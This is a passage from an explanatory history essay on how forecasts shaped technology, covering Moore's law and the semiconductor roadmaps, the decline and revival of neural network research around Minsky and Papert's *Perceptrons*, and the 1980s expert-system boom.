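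Neither forecast seems to have influenced the industry much at first. In an interview for *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006), Moore said of the 1975 version, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". Mollick also shows that the law looks more accurate in hindsight than it was, because people kept changing its meaning. It began as a claim about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component, became one about the most complex memory chips, and later also covered processor speed. The popular version has a doubling every 18 months, a figure Moore denied ever giving. Mollick measured memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months.

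### How the forecast became a schedule

By the 1980s, makers of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, expected a new generation with four times the capacity every three years. Flamm calls this a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Each company kept to the schedule because it expected its competitors to, even if a different pace would otherwise have been more profitable.

Mollick describes how most American manufacturers of the 64K memory chip fell behind around 1980. They tried new methods that would also prepare them for the next generation, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing designs instead, reached the market almost two years earlier and took most of it. Mollick argues that without foreign competitors, the whole generation of chips would have arrived late. Moore thought the curve had helped the Japanese companies because it showed them where the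 industry was going. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview with Scientific American, he said it was "the best thing I ever did" for them.

Competition gives a chip maker a reason to keep up, but it cannot do so alone. To make a chip, a machine projects a pattern of light onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive material called resist. Finer patterns can require a new machine and a new resist, which usually come from different companies. A published forecast helps them coordinate:

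1. The toolmaker has to start developing the machine years before anyone can use it. It will lose money if the resist or the customers' factories aren't ready in time.
2. The materials supplier has the same problem, because nobody will buy the new resist without the machine.
3. The chip maker has to plan its factory before either product exists, and the factory will stand idle if one of them is late.
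4. A forecast that everyone has read names a year and a pattern size. Each company now has reason to expect the others to aim for that year, so its own investment becomes less risky.
5. If all three deliver, the forecast was right, and they will trust the next one more.

Suppose three companies must each spend $100 million, and each gets back $250 million if all three are ready on time and nothing otherwise. A company that gives each of the other two a 60 percent chance of being ready expects 0.6 × 0.6 × $250 million, or $90 million, so it doesn't invest. At 70 percent it expects $122.5 million and invests, so a modest rise in confidence can change the decision. If the company depended on nine others instead of two, it would need to be about 90 percent confident in each. A common schedule is therefore more useful when a new generation requires more suppliers.

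American companies began writing such schedules in 1987, when they were planning SEMATECH, a research consortium that received half its money from the Defense Department. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, gathered about 200 people from companies, universities and government to write a 15-year roadmap, with Moore as chair. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how working groups on subjects such as lithography (the printing of patterns) and packaging listed what each generation would need and by when. The group that updated the roadmap in 1994 assumed that components per chip would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but the participants could not agree on what slowdown to plan for instead.

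The roadmap became international in 1998, when European, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese associations joined. Its editors knew that readers might mistake a target for a prediction. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) marked in red every target that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing, and warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat all the numbers as certain.

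### What belief could change

In 1996 Moore said that once something like his law is established, "it becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". He attributed this to the roadmap and to every company's fear of falling behind. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) quotes his remarks, along with those of the computer scientist Carver Mead, who said that the law was "about human belief" and that Moore had given people "permission to believe" that progress would continue. But Mead had helped to justify that belief himself by calculating in the early 1970s that much smaller transistors would still work.

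A formula based on Flamm's analysis helps to separate the effect of belief from the effect of engineering. If a component in each new generation costs a fraction *r* of what it cost in the last one, and generations are *T* years apart, then

cost after one year = cost now × *r*^(1/*T*)

In Flamm's estimate for memory chips, each generation had four times the components on 1.4 times the silicon, and silicon cost about the same per unit of area. The cost per component was therefore multiplied by *r* = 1.4 / 4, or 0.35, with each generation. With three years between generations, that cost falls by 30 percent a year. With two years, it falls by 41 percent. Companies can shorten *T*, the time between generations, by agreeing on a date and spending more to meet it. Whether *r* is below 1 depends on whether the smaller components work and how much they cost to make. If *r* were 1, a faster schedule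 would bring new generations sooner without lowering the cost per component.

The interval did shorten in the 1990s. SEMATECH had made faster introductions a goal in 1992, and chips soon overtook the roadmap:

| Smallest feature | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Actual introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 micrometers | 1998 | 1997 |
| 0.18 micrometers | 2001 | 1999 |
| 0.13 micrometers | 2004 | 2001 |

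Flamm thinks the cycle may have sped up because announcing specific targets convinced suppliers that it would. He adds that this effect may be impossible to measure, because Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were putting pressure on everyone at the same time. The table also shows that companies sometimes departed from the roadmap. In 1999 the roadmap called for a return to a slower cycle, and the industry ignored it. Moore attributed this to each participant trying to get ahead of the schedule. If he was right, the dates in the 1994 roadmap were slightly self-defeating, because publishing them gave companies a target to beat.

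Physical problems kept other forecasts that insiders believed from coming true. When Moore made his 1975 prediction, he expected yearly doubling to last until about 1980 because Intel was developing large memories from charge-coupled devices, a very compact type of circuit. Moore recalls in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that stray particles from the packaging material corrupted the stored data. The larger memories never went on sale, and the slowdown in doubling began immediately.

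Processor speed is a more important example. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion, it switches faster while the chip's power use per unit of area stays the same. For three decades, smaller transistors therefore made computers faster with little extra heat. By the mid-2000s, transistors leaked so much current that engineers could no longer lower the voltage as before, and faster chips would have overheated. The 2001 roadmap included targets for clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second, as far ahead as 2016. Frequency was the part of the forecast that users noticed most, and it leveled off at around 4 billion steps per second. Manufacturers started putting several processors on each chip, and the number of transistors kept growing as forecast.

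### The price of staying on the curve

Each generation also needed more expensive factories. Schaller reports that the cost of a new plant rose from $14 million in 1966 to $1.5 billion in 1995, doubling about every four years. When Moore and his colleagues set up Intel's first factory in 1968, a typical piece of equipment cost $12,000. In 1995 Moore expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years, a thousand times the 1968 price, although it would process hardly any more silicon wafers per hour. Each wafer had become only 16 times larger in area.

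Moore concluded that money would increasingly determine the pace of progress. He extended the industry's growth trend to show that it couldn't continue. If it did, chip sales would equal 1 percent of world output by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. One analyst Schaller quotes predicted that shrinking transistors would stop making economic sense between 2003 and 2005. That forecast was wrong, and Moore was less worried by 1997, when Intel was building plants for more than $2.5 billion and he saw no shortage of capital.

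Higher costs left fewer companies able to compete. By the mid-2010s only a handful still made the most advanced chips, and they could coordinate their plans directly with suppliers. This probably made a public schedule less useful, while physical limits made it harder to write. The last international roadmap of the old kind appeared in 2016. Its successor covers whole computing systems as well as chips. Manufacturers have kept fitting more transistors on a chip since then, so they evidently did not need the roadmap to make progress, though they may have moved more slowly without it.

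### Whether the roadmap crowded out other devices

The roadmap could have harmed alternative technologies by directing money away from them. From 1992 it was based on the assumption that the industry would continue with CMOS, the standard way of building transistors in silicon, and it left out technologies based on other materials. The US government used the roadmap to set research priorities, and SEMATECH organized its programs around it. Spencer and Seidel approved of this partly because it reduced duplicated research. Kitcher's model of the division of labor suggests a drawback, since some research that looks duplicated provides a fallback if the main approach fails.

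Silicon's advantage was also cumulative, as in Arthur's account of competing technologies. Moore wrote in 1965 that silicon would predominate partly "because of the technology which has already evolved around it". A new device had to compete with the silicon chips that would exist when it was ready, and people expected those to be far better than current ones. IBM spent more than a decade on computers made from superconducting switches. It gave up in 1983, when trouble with a memory chip threatened to delay the project long enough for silicon to catch up. Designers of specialized processors faced a similar problem as long as ordinary processors became faster every year. This is part of the argument that available hardware decides which AI methods succeed.

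On the other hand, IBM's project shows that a rival technology could get serious funding for years. The 2001 roadmap said that most known techniques would reach their limits within 10 to 15 years and that researchers should identify and test possible replacements for standard silicon transistors. SIA's *2005 Annual Report* called for a "major research program" on new materials and device structures, because the trade association expected CMOS to stop shrinking around 2020. It also estimated that a new technology takes about 15 years to go from basic research to a product, so research on a replacement had to start right away.

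The roadmap probably concentrated research on silicon, at least in the 1990s. There is much less reason to think it kept a better technology from emerging. Silicon chips were improving quickly and cheaply, and an investor with a promising alternative could have made a fortune. But nobody gave the alternatives comparable resources, so most of them remain untested as competitors to silicon.

### Which kind of forecast it was, and how AI differs

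Moore's 1965 forecast was mostly an ordinary prediction that came true because the economics were right. From the 1980s, the law was mainly an accelerating forecast. Companies would have developed smaller transistors anyway because they were cheaper and better, but a common schedule probably sped up the work. Some predictions that a particular generation of chips would arrive in a particular year may have been strictly self-fulfilling, because suppliers would have missed the date without a common target. Moore's remark is accurate if it refers to those dates, but overstated if it means that belief made the technology possible.

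Forecasts about scaling AI can work similarly when they persuade chip makers, data-center builders and power companies to prepare for the same demand. But AI has no counterpart to the roadmap, which hundreds of engineers from competing companies negotiated and published. A few laboratories and their suppliers make most of the plans, and the public hears about those plans largely from people who are also raising money.

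The targets also differ in how directly they can be measured. A roadmap committee could specify a feature 0.13 micrometers wide, and others could check with a microscope whether a manufacturer had made one. (This became less clear later, when companies kept reducing the number of nanometers in a generation's name after it had stopped matching any particular dimension on the chip.) AI companies can schedule training compute, but that is only an input. Researchers have to rely on benchmarks to find out what the resulting systems can do, and benchmarks measure useful ability only indirectly.

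## The abandonment of neural networks in the 1960s

A forecast of failure can also fulfill itself, if researchers abandon the approach and it then produces few results. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), the fullest account of the field's early history, draws on interviews with many of the people involved. It shows that research began to decline several years before 1969, when two prominent computer scientists published a book about the limits of neural networks. People often say instead that research flourished until the book appeared and then almost stopped until 1986. The Open University's teaching material repeats part of this story, noting that the book often gets the credit for ending generous funding.

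### The perceptron and its publicity

In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron, a neural network that learned to sort images into categories. The version his team built, the Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 light sensors in a square grid. The sensors fed 512 association units, each connected to at most 40 sensors, and the association units fed eight output units. Learning changed only the connections from the association units to the output units, so researchers now call this a single-layer network.

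Each adjustable connection has a weight. An output unit adds up the weights of its active connections and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The learning rule works like this:

1. Show the machine an example and check whether the output unit fires.
2. If the answer is right, leave everything as it is.
3. If the unit should have fired but didn't, raise the weights of the active connections and lower the threshold.
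4. If the unit fired when it shouldn't have, lower those weights and raise the threshold.

Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights can do the task, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections, but for some tasks no such weights exist.

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for the project, presented it to the press in July 1958. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer, and it learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of an image, answering correctly 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding at ONR, later told Olazaran that the agency welcomed the publicity because it led to more support.

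Rosenblatt compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", although he had made some bold predictions himself. He was more careful in his technical work. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier connections. He also explained that the perceptron treated two images as similar if they overlapped, so it couldn't recognize a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape.

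### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky had been at school with Rosenblatt and had worked on neural networks before turning to symbolic AI. He and the mathematician Seymour Papert began studying the perceptron's limits at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1963, and published the study as *Perceptrons* in 1969. They wanted to influence which research got funded. Minsky told Olazaran that perceptron researchers were seeking funds for bigger machines although the work didn't seem to be making progress. Papert later wrote that misleading attempts at practical applications were wasting money and effort.

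The simplest task beyond a single layer is "exclusive or" (XOR), which means one or the other but not both. A unit with two inputs should fire if exactly one of them is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. Each of the four possible cases then imposes a condition:

| First input | Second input | Should it fire? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | *a* > *t* |
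| 0 | 1 | Yes | *b* > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | No | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is zero or more, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. The last condition requires the opposite, so no weights can satisfy all four.

A drawing shows the same thing. The four cases are the corners of a square, with the first input on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. The weights and threshold define a straight line, and the unit fires only for points on one side of it. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the firing side, so is every point between them, including the center of the square. But (0, 0) and (1, 1) must both be on the other side, and the center is also between them, so it would have to be on that side too.

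Rosenblatt's rule never stops making corrections on this task. If the weights and threshold start at zero and change by 1 with each correction, by the third pass through the table the unit is in a permanent loop in which it gets every case wrong.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output lets the network compute XOR. The unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. One active input gives a total of 1, so the output fires, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it doesn't. This was already known in 1969. J. K. Hawkins had used XOR to explain the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review, and researchers knew that more layers would remove those limits. They didn't know how a network could learn the right weights for the extra layers.

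Minsky and Papert's own theorems concerned larger images. One was about parity, meaning whether the number of active sensors is odd, which extends XOR to many inputs. They proved that computing parity requires at least one association unit connected to every sensor. On the Mark 1, that unit would need 400 connections instead of 40, which defeats the purpose of combining simple local observations.

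Another theorem was about connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose each association unit takes input from only a small part of the image. Take a figure in two pieces, drawn so that changing either its left end or its right end would join them, but changing both would leave two pieces again. No unit takes input from both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the output's total. If each change alone is enough to push the total over the threshold, both together push it further over, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as one piece. The two ends correspond to the two inputs in XOR. An ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily by going through the image point by point.

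### How a conjecture came to count as a refutation

These theorems are correct, but they cover only networks with one layer of adjustable connections. For networks with several such layers, Minsky and Papert offered a forecast instead of a theorem: "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

Experts disagreed even about what the theorems meant. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people are bad at parity too, since nobody can look at a newspaper photograph and see whether it has an odd number of dots. So a model of human perception could fail at parity and still be a good model. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as the final structure, when its supporters saw it as "a temporary handhold". Bernard Widrow, who had led a neural network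 group at Stanford, thought the book irrelevant because his group had already been working with more sophisticated networks.

AI researchers nevertheless widely took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. In a later article in Social Studies of Science, Olazaran calls this the official interpretation and argues that it resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, including how resources were allocated within it and its need for legitimacy. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a research funder within the US Defense Department, was already paying for symbolic AI. If Minsky and Papert had refuted neural networks, ARPA's choice looked like a response to evidence rather than a bet on one of two unproven approaches.

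In a 1976 paper, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence might work as part of the evidence for their approach. But competing hypotheses were scarce partly because few people had money or encouragement to develop them, so the neglect of other approaches was treated as evidence for symbolic AI.

Minsky and Papert later gave different accounts of their influence. In 1981 Minsky told The New Yorker that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". Papert wrote in 1988, when neural networks were popular again, that the field had wrongly used the book as proof that such networks were universally bad. In his essay *One AI or Many?*, he calls the standard history "a romantic story" in which he has an assigned role.

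Olazaran assumes from the start that evidence alone never ends a controversy, and that one side's technical superiority results from its victory and cannot cause it. These assumptions keep him from concluding that researchers abandoned neural networks mainly because their machines didn't work, though his interviews contain plenty of evidence that this was a major reason.

### Money from the Navy and from ARPA

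ONR, which was Rosenblatt's main supporter and perhaps his only one, had far less money than ARPA. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that in the 1960s ONR had about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Rosenblatt failed to get the larger sums he wanted from ARPA or the National Science Foundation, and Denicoff was certain that this happened well before 1969.

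Denicoff was recalling events from two decades earlier, and one of Rosenblatt's colleagues gave a different account. At a memorial in 1971, Richard O'Brien of Cornell University said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently. O'Brien blamed the loss on the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon's 1970 research budget to work with direct military relevance. The two accounts may be compatible if the larger sum included money for Rosenblatt's other projects, such as experiments on memory in rats.

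ARPA's preference for symbolic AI probably owed more to personal connections than to any argument about perceptrons. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that J. C. R. Licklider, a former MIT professor, ran ARPA's computing office and gave MIT large sums without formal competitive review. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. Rosenblatt was at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to his machine, as he had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. Denicoff also recalled that Rosenblatt promised few practical applications.

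More money might not have helped Rosenblatt much. Yovits thought a larger perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time, and Denicoff warned against assuming that a bigger grant would have brought faster progress.

### Where the researchers went

Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had developed their own learning rule for single-layer networks at Stanford. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule for networks with several adjustable layers. Around 1965 he changed direction because the single-layer rule was working very well in other devices. It let an antenna reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines. It later became standard in modems.

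At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a group under Charles Rosen had built a learning machine called Minos. By about 1965 the group's funding was running out, and its members couldn't train more than one layer either. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Then they proposed a mobile robot, Shakey, that would plan its actions using an internal model of its surroundings. Rosen needed up to two years to persuade ARPA to pay for it, and he recalled that this was hard partly because some of the people he had to convince already disliked perceptrons.

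Rosenblatt kept working, with little money left, on a perceptron called Tobermory that he hoped would see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday. His death left the approach without its best-known advocate at a time when someone needed to answer the book's criticisms.

Widrow and the SRI group left before 1969, so the book's publication can't explain why. The forecast of failure could still have contributed, since Minsky had criticized perceptrons in print by 1961 and argued with Rosenblatt at conferences even earlier. But the main reason Widrow and the members of the SRI group gave Olazaran was that they had worked hard on training several layers and failed. They believed in the approach and had funding at least until the middle of the decade, so the negative forecast probably did the field very little harm before 1966. It did more harm afterward, when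 it discouraged new people from trying the problem that the first generation hadn't solved.

### AI research in the 1970s

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. Many popular histories describe one from 1974 to 1980 and list *Perceptrons* among its causes. Haigh argues there was no general winter in those years. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books.

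Haigh accepts that some laboratories suffered. In 1973 the US Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, which most affected the few laboratories that had depended on ARPA's easy money. Their researchers were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote lectures, so their difficulties may have shaped how the whole field remembers the decade.

Britain had its own forecast of failure in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical report on AI for the Science Research Council, which funded research there. He supported industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed ambitious attempts to combine them in a science of machine intelligence. According to Haigh, the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important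 AI center. If so, the council already intended to make the cut and the forecast gave it a reason, much as Olazaran believes the official history of the perceptron provided a reason for ARPA's spending. Haigh considers it unclear whether the report caused a wider collapse in funding.

The membership figures are a better guide to how many people were interested in AI than to how many worked on it, because anyone curious could join SIGART, and they don't separate symbolic AI from neural networks. They do show that people in general weren't giving up on AI. Together with SRI's change of direction, they suggest that the field kept growing while new researchers mostly learned symbolic methods. By 1975, a student who might have worked on training multilayer networks ten years earlier was more likely to be writing LISP programs.

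### Backpropagation and the revival

The solution to the training problem was backpropagation, a way of working out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. The units in early networks jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so a small change in a weight usually had no effect on the output and gave no hint of which way to adjust it. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly along an S-shaped curve. It then works as follows:

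1. Run an example through the network and compare each output with the correct answer.
2. Multiply each output unit's error by the slope of its curve, which shows how strongly the unit would respond to a small change. The result is the unit's error signal.
3. Give every unit in the layer before a share of the blame, using the formula below.
4. Repeat this for any earlier layers, then change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the total error.

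blame for a unit = slope of its curve × Σ (error signal of each unit it feeds × weight of the connection)

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in 1986 and presented it as an answer to Minsky and Papert's challenge. Their networks learned XOR after 2,232 presentations of examples, and parity with four inputs after 45,200. David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently developed similar techniques by 1985. Soon afterward Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text. It reached 95 percent accuracy on its training words after about 12 hours on a VAX, a computer common in universities.

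Researchers returned to neural networks quickly. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, who studied publications in the field, estimated that the community grew from about 200 people to 1,200 in the late 1980s. A meeting in Utah in 1986 had 160 participants, and one in San Diego the following year had 1,500. When a speaker in Utah mentioned Widrow's work from 1963, Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody recognized him.

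Minsky and Papert forecast failure again in 1988. They warned that methods of this kind work on easy problems but usually become impractical on large ones, and that a few small demonstrations proved little. This time hardly any researchers left the field. Minsky and Papert were as eminent as before and made a similar argument, but the method now worked on problems that the first generation could not solve, and anyone with a computer could check. This suggests that their pessimism was persuasive in the 1960s largely because their opponents had no results on networks with several layers.

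### How many years the forecast cost

The best evidence that the forecast caused a delay is the experience of Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s who had worked out a method essentially equivalent to backpropagation. By his account, he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and Minsky told him it wasn't promising. Around 1972 he wrote a short paper applying the method to networks with several layers, but his thesis committee wanted something more substantial, so he used the method to forecast political trends in his 1974 thesis instead. Minsky confirmed to Olazaran that he knew of Werbos's idea and had thought it impractical because it needed so many repetitions and could get stuck on a poor solution.

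Hardware limited demonstrations less than one might expect. The parity network of 1986 had only 20 weights between its units, and training it took 45,200 presentations, or very roughly 5 to 10 million arithmetic operations. The IBM 704 that Rosenblatt used in 1958 could perform several thousand a second, so it might have finished in about an hour. Papert told Olazaran that anyone could have done these experiments without much funding even in the 1960s. Useful applications needed more computation, and before the first VAX went on sale in 1977, a training run like NETtalk's would have taken up an expensive machine for a long time.

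If Werbos had found support in 1972, the revival could have started at most about 14 years earlier. A small group might have demonstrated the method within a year or two, but probably couldn't have attracted many others until the late 1970s, when ordinary university departments had computers fast enough to use it. On that reasoning, the negative forecast delayed the revival by five to ten years. The true delay could be close to zero, because Minsky's objections were partly technical and other researchers might have had the same doubts without his book. A few people, including Stephen Grossberg, worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s without starting a revival.

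Minsky and Papert's conjecture that networks with several layers would be sterile had no time limit, and it was wrong. If it had covered only the 1970s, it would have come true, and would probably have been partly self-fulfilling, because few people were looking for the method that would have refuted it. The later effects are harder to judge. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that established the approach in 2012, depended on chips and image collections that an earlier revival would not have produced by itself, so the abandonment of neural networks may have delayed today's systems by less than it delayed backpropagation.

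## Expert systems and the failed predictions of the 1980s

In the early 1980s, leading researchers in symbolic AI forecast that computers would soon reason as well as human experts. Governments and companies believed them and spent billions of dollars, and many researchers took up the approach or joined the companies selling it. The forecast still failed, which makes expert systems the main counterexample to the idea that enough belief can make any technology work.

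### Rules as a route to intelligence

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Edward Shortliffe wrote one of the first, MYCIN, at Stanford in the early 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections. A typical rule, in plain English, was:

IF the organism stains gram-positive, AND it is round, AND it grows in chains, THEN it is probably a streptococcus (certainty 0.7).

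A separate part of the program, the inference engine, decided which rules to use:

1. Start with a possible conclusion, such as that the organism is a streptococcus.
2. Find every rule that could support it.
3. Check each rule's conditions. If other rules can settle a condition, go to those rules first. Otherwise, ask the doctor.
4. Combine the certainties of all the rules that apply.

If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, the result was

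combined certainty = *a* + *b* × (1 − *a*)

so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82. The formula treats the two rules as separate evidence. If both relied on the same laboratory finding, MYCIN counted it twice.

According to Defense Media Network, MYCIN had around 600 rules and was right on 69 percent of a set of test cases, about as often as human specialists. Doctors never used it in routine care, but its design had commercial promise because a programmer could remove the medical rules and sell the rest as a "shell" for other subjects.

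Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and the best-known promoter of expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. Haigh tells his story in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another column for Communications of the ACM. Feigenbaum's claim was about narrow subjects, but others predicted, more boldly, that many more rules, run on faster machines, would produce broad competence. In *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA (the US military research agency, formerly ARPA) put the average expert system at 2,000 rules. It estimated that a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle would need 6,500 and a system for commanding an aircraft carrier's battle group 20,000, and set a general goal of 30,000. Douglas Lenat went further with Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge. He thought this would take about 2,000 years of human labor, after which Cyc could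 learn everything else by reading.

### One country's forecast as another's reason to spend

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and set up an institute, ICOT, to run it. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the aim as a new kind of computer that would use many processors at once to draw logical inferences from stored knowledge.

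In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented this plan to Americans as a threat, warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. Feigenbaum wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". DARPA published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative that October. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, linked the initiative to President Reagan's military buildup and to fears in Congress about Japan. American companies formed a research consortium, MCC, which paid for Cyc. Britain launched the Alvey program in 1983, and the European Community followed with ESPRIT.

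The governments that responded to Japan didn't have to be confident that the technology would work. Suppose a minister thinks Japan has only a 10 percent chance of success, but that success would cost the minister's country $10 billion in lost industry. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a $500 million program that would prevent it looks worthwhile, even though the minister thinks the forecast is probably wrong. Each new program also gives other governments more reason to worry.

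The figures for Japan come from Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, and the estimate for companies comes from Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*.

| Program | Period | Money | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion, or about $417 million | Parallel computers for logical inference |
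| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | $600 million planned for the first five years; about $1 billion extra in total | Machine intelligence for a vehicle, a pilot's assistant and battle management |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988 | About £350 million from government and industry | Advanced computing, including knowledge-based systems |
| Companies | 1985 alone | About $1 billion | Expert systems for sale or internal use |

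Japan's project was smaller than the American response to it. It employed around 100 young engineers, most on loan from companies. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that its purpose was always basic research for the international community, not industrial competitiveness. This argument was convenient by then, because the project had produced little of commercial value, but it fits the aims ICOT described.

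Some of the people making the forecast also stood to gain from it. Feigenbaum cofounded three companies, two of which, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, won Strategic Computing contracts. Large companies such as IBM and General Motors built their own expert systems. Startups sold expert-system shells, consulting and Lisp machines, which were workstations with processors designed to run Lisp. By 1984 there weren't enough researchers to absorb the money. In *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the record of a panel at the main American AI conference in 1984, Roger Schank of Yale recalled a DARPA official telling him that the agency had more research money than researchers to give it to.

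### Why the money did not rescue the approach

Money could buy faster computers, but expert systems were short of rules. To get them, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, drafted some rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake back through the system's reasoning and returned to the expert with more questions. DARPA acknowledged in its 1983 plan that getting experts to spell out what they knew was the slowest part of building a system. It budgeted for work on the problem, but many of its numerical targets were for speed, such as running 12,000 rules a second instead of 50 to 100.

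Rules also get harder to add as their number grows, because a new rule can interfere with any of the old ones. The first version of XCON, a program that worked out how to assemble computers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), had 480 rules, which form about 115,000 pairs. A system with 30,000 rules has about 450 million pairs. Most pairs never interact, but somebody has to find the ones that do. Haigh says Cyc fell short of Lenat's vision partly because it was difficult to keep one enormous knowledge base consistent.

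Expert systems were also brittle: their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. A program with rules only for bacterial infections will still try to identify a bacterium when the patient has a virus. A doctor would notice that something was off, using general knowledge that nobody had thought to write down. Adding rules extends the range of cases a program can handle, but gives it no way to detect a case outside that range. Most expert systems also couldn't learn from their mistakes, so people had to correct them by hand whenever the world changed.

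This made upkeep expensive. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $150,000 a year, the total was still under $9 million, so the systems were probably a good investment for DEC. A company with a tenth of the sales and an equally complicated product might save only $4 million and need nearly as many staff, because the number of rules depends on the product, not on sales. The boom also made upkeep more expensive by driving up the wages of AI specialists.

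Some systems worked but solved too small a part of the problem. Senator points out that diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so automating it saves little time. Customers also had limited use for shells, which were expert systems sold without the knowledge they needed, because most of the cost was in adding that knowledge.

Lisp machines failed for a different reason. Moore's law, which AI researchers were counting on to make their programs faster, also improved the ordinary workstations that competed with Lisp machines. If a Lisp machine runs LISP five times as fast as an ordinary workstation of the same price, and ordinary workstations double in speed every two years, the advantage disappears in a little over four and a half years unless the manufacturer keeps designing new processors. The manufacturer also has far fewer customers to pay for those processors. By the late 1980s,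 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had taken over the market, which helped put Lisp machine companies out of business.

DARPA's attempt to build a universal expert-system shell shows the limits of generous funding. In the mid-1980s it hired Teknowledge to develop ABE, a framework for building and combining all kinds of expert systems, and gave IntelliCorp a similar assignment as a hedge. Teknowledge's first two-year contract was worth about $1.8 million. The company delivered ABE late and couldn't sell it. In the fall of 1987 the computer scientist Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He had argued that expert systems succeeded through clever specialized programming rather than any general principle of intelligence, and he told both companies not to expect more support for their shells after their contracts ended. DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle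 at the end of that year and later shifted its attention to high-performance computing.

### What the programs did achieve

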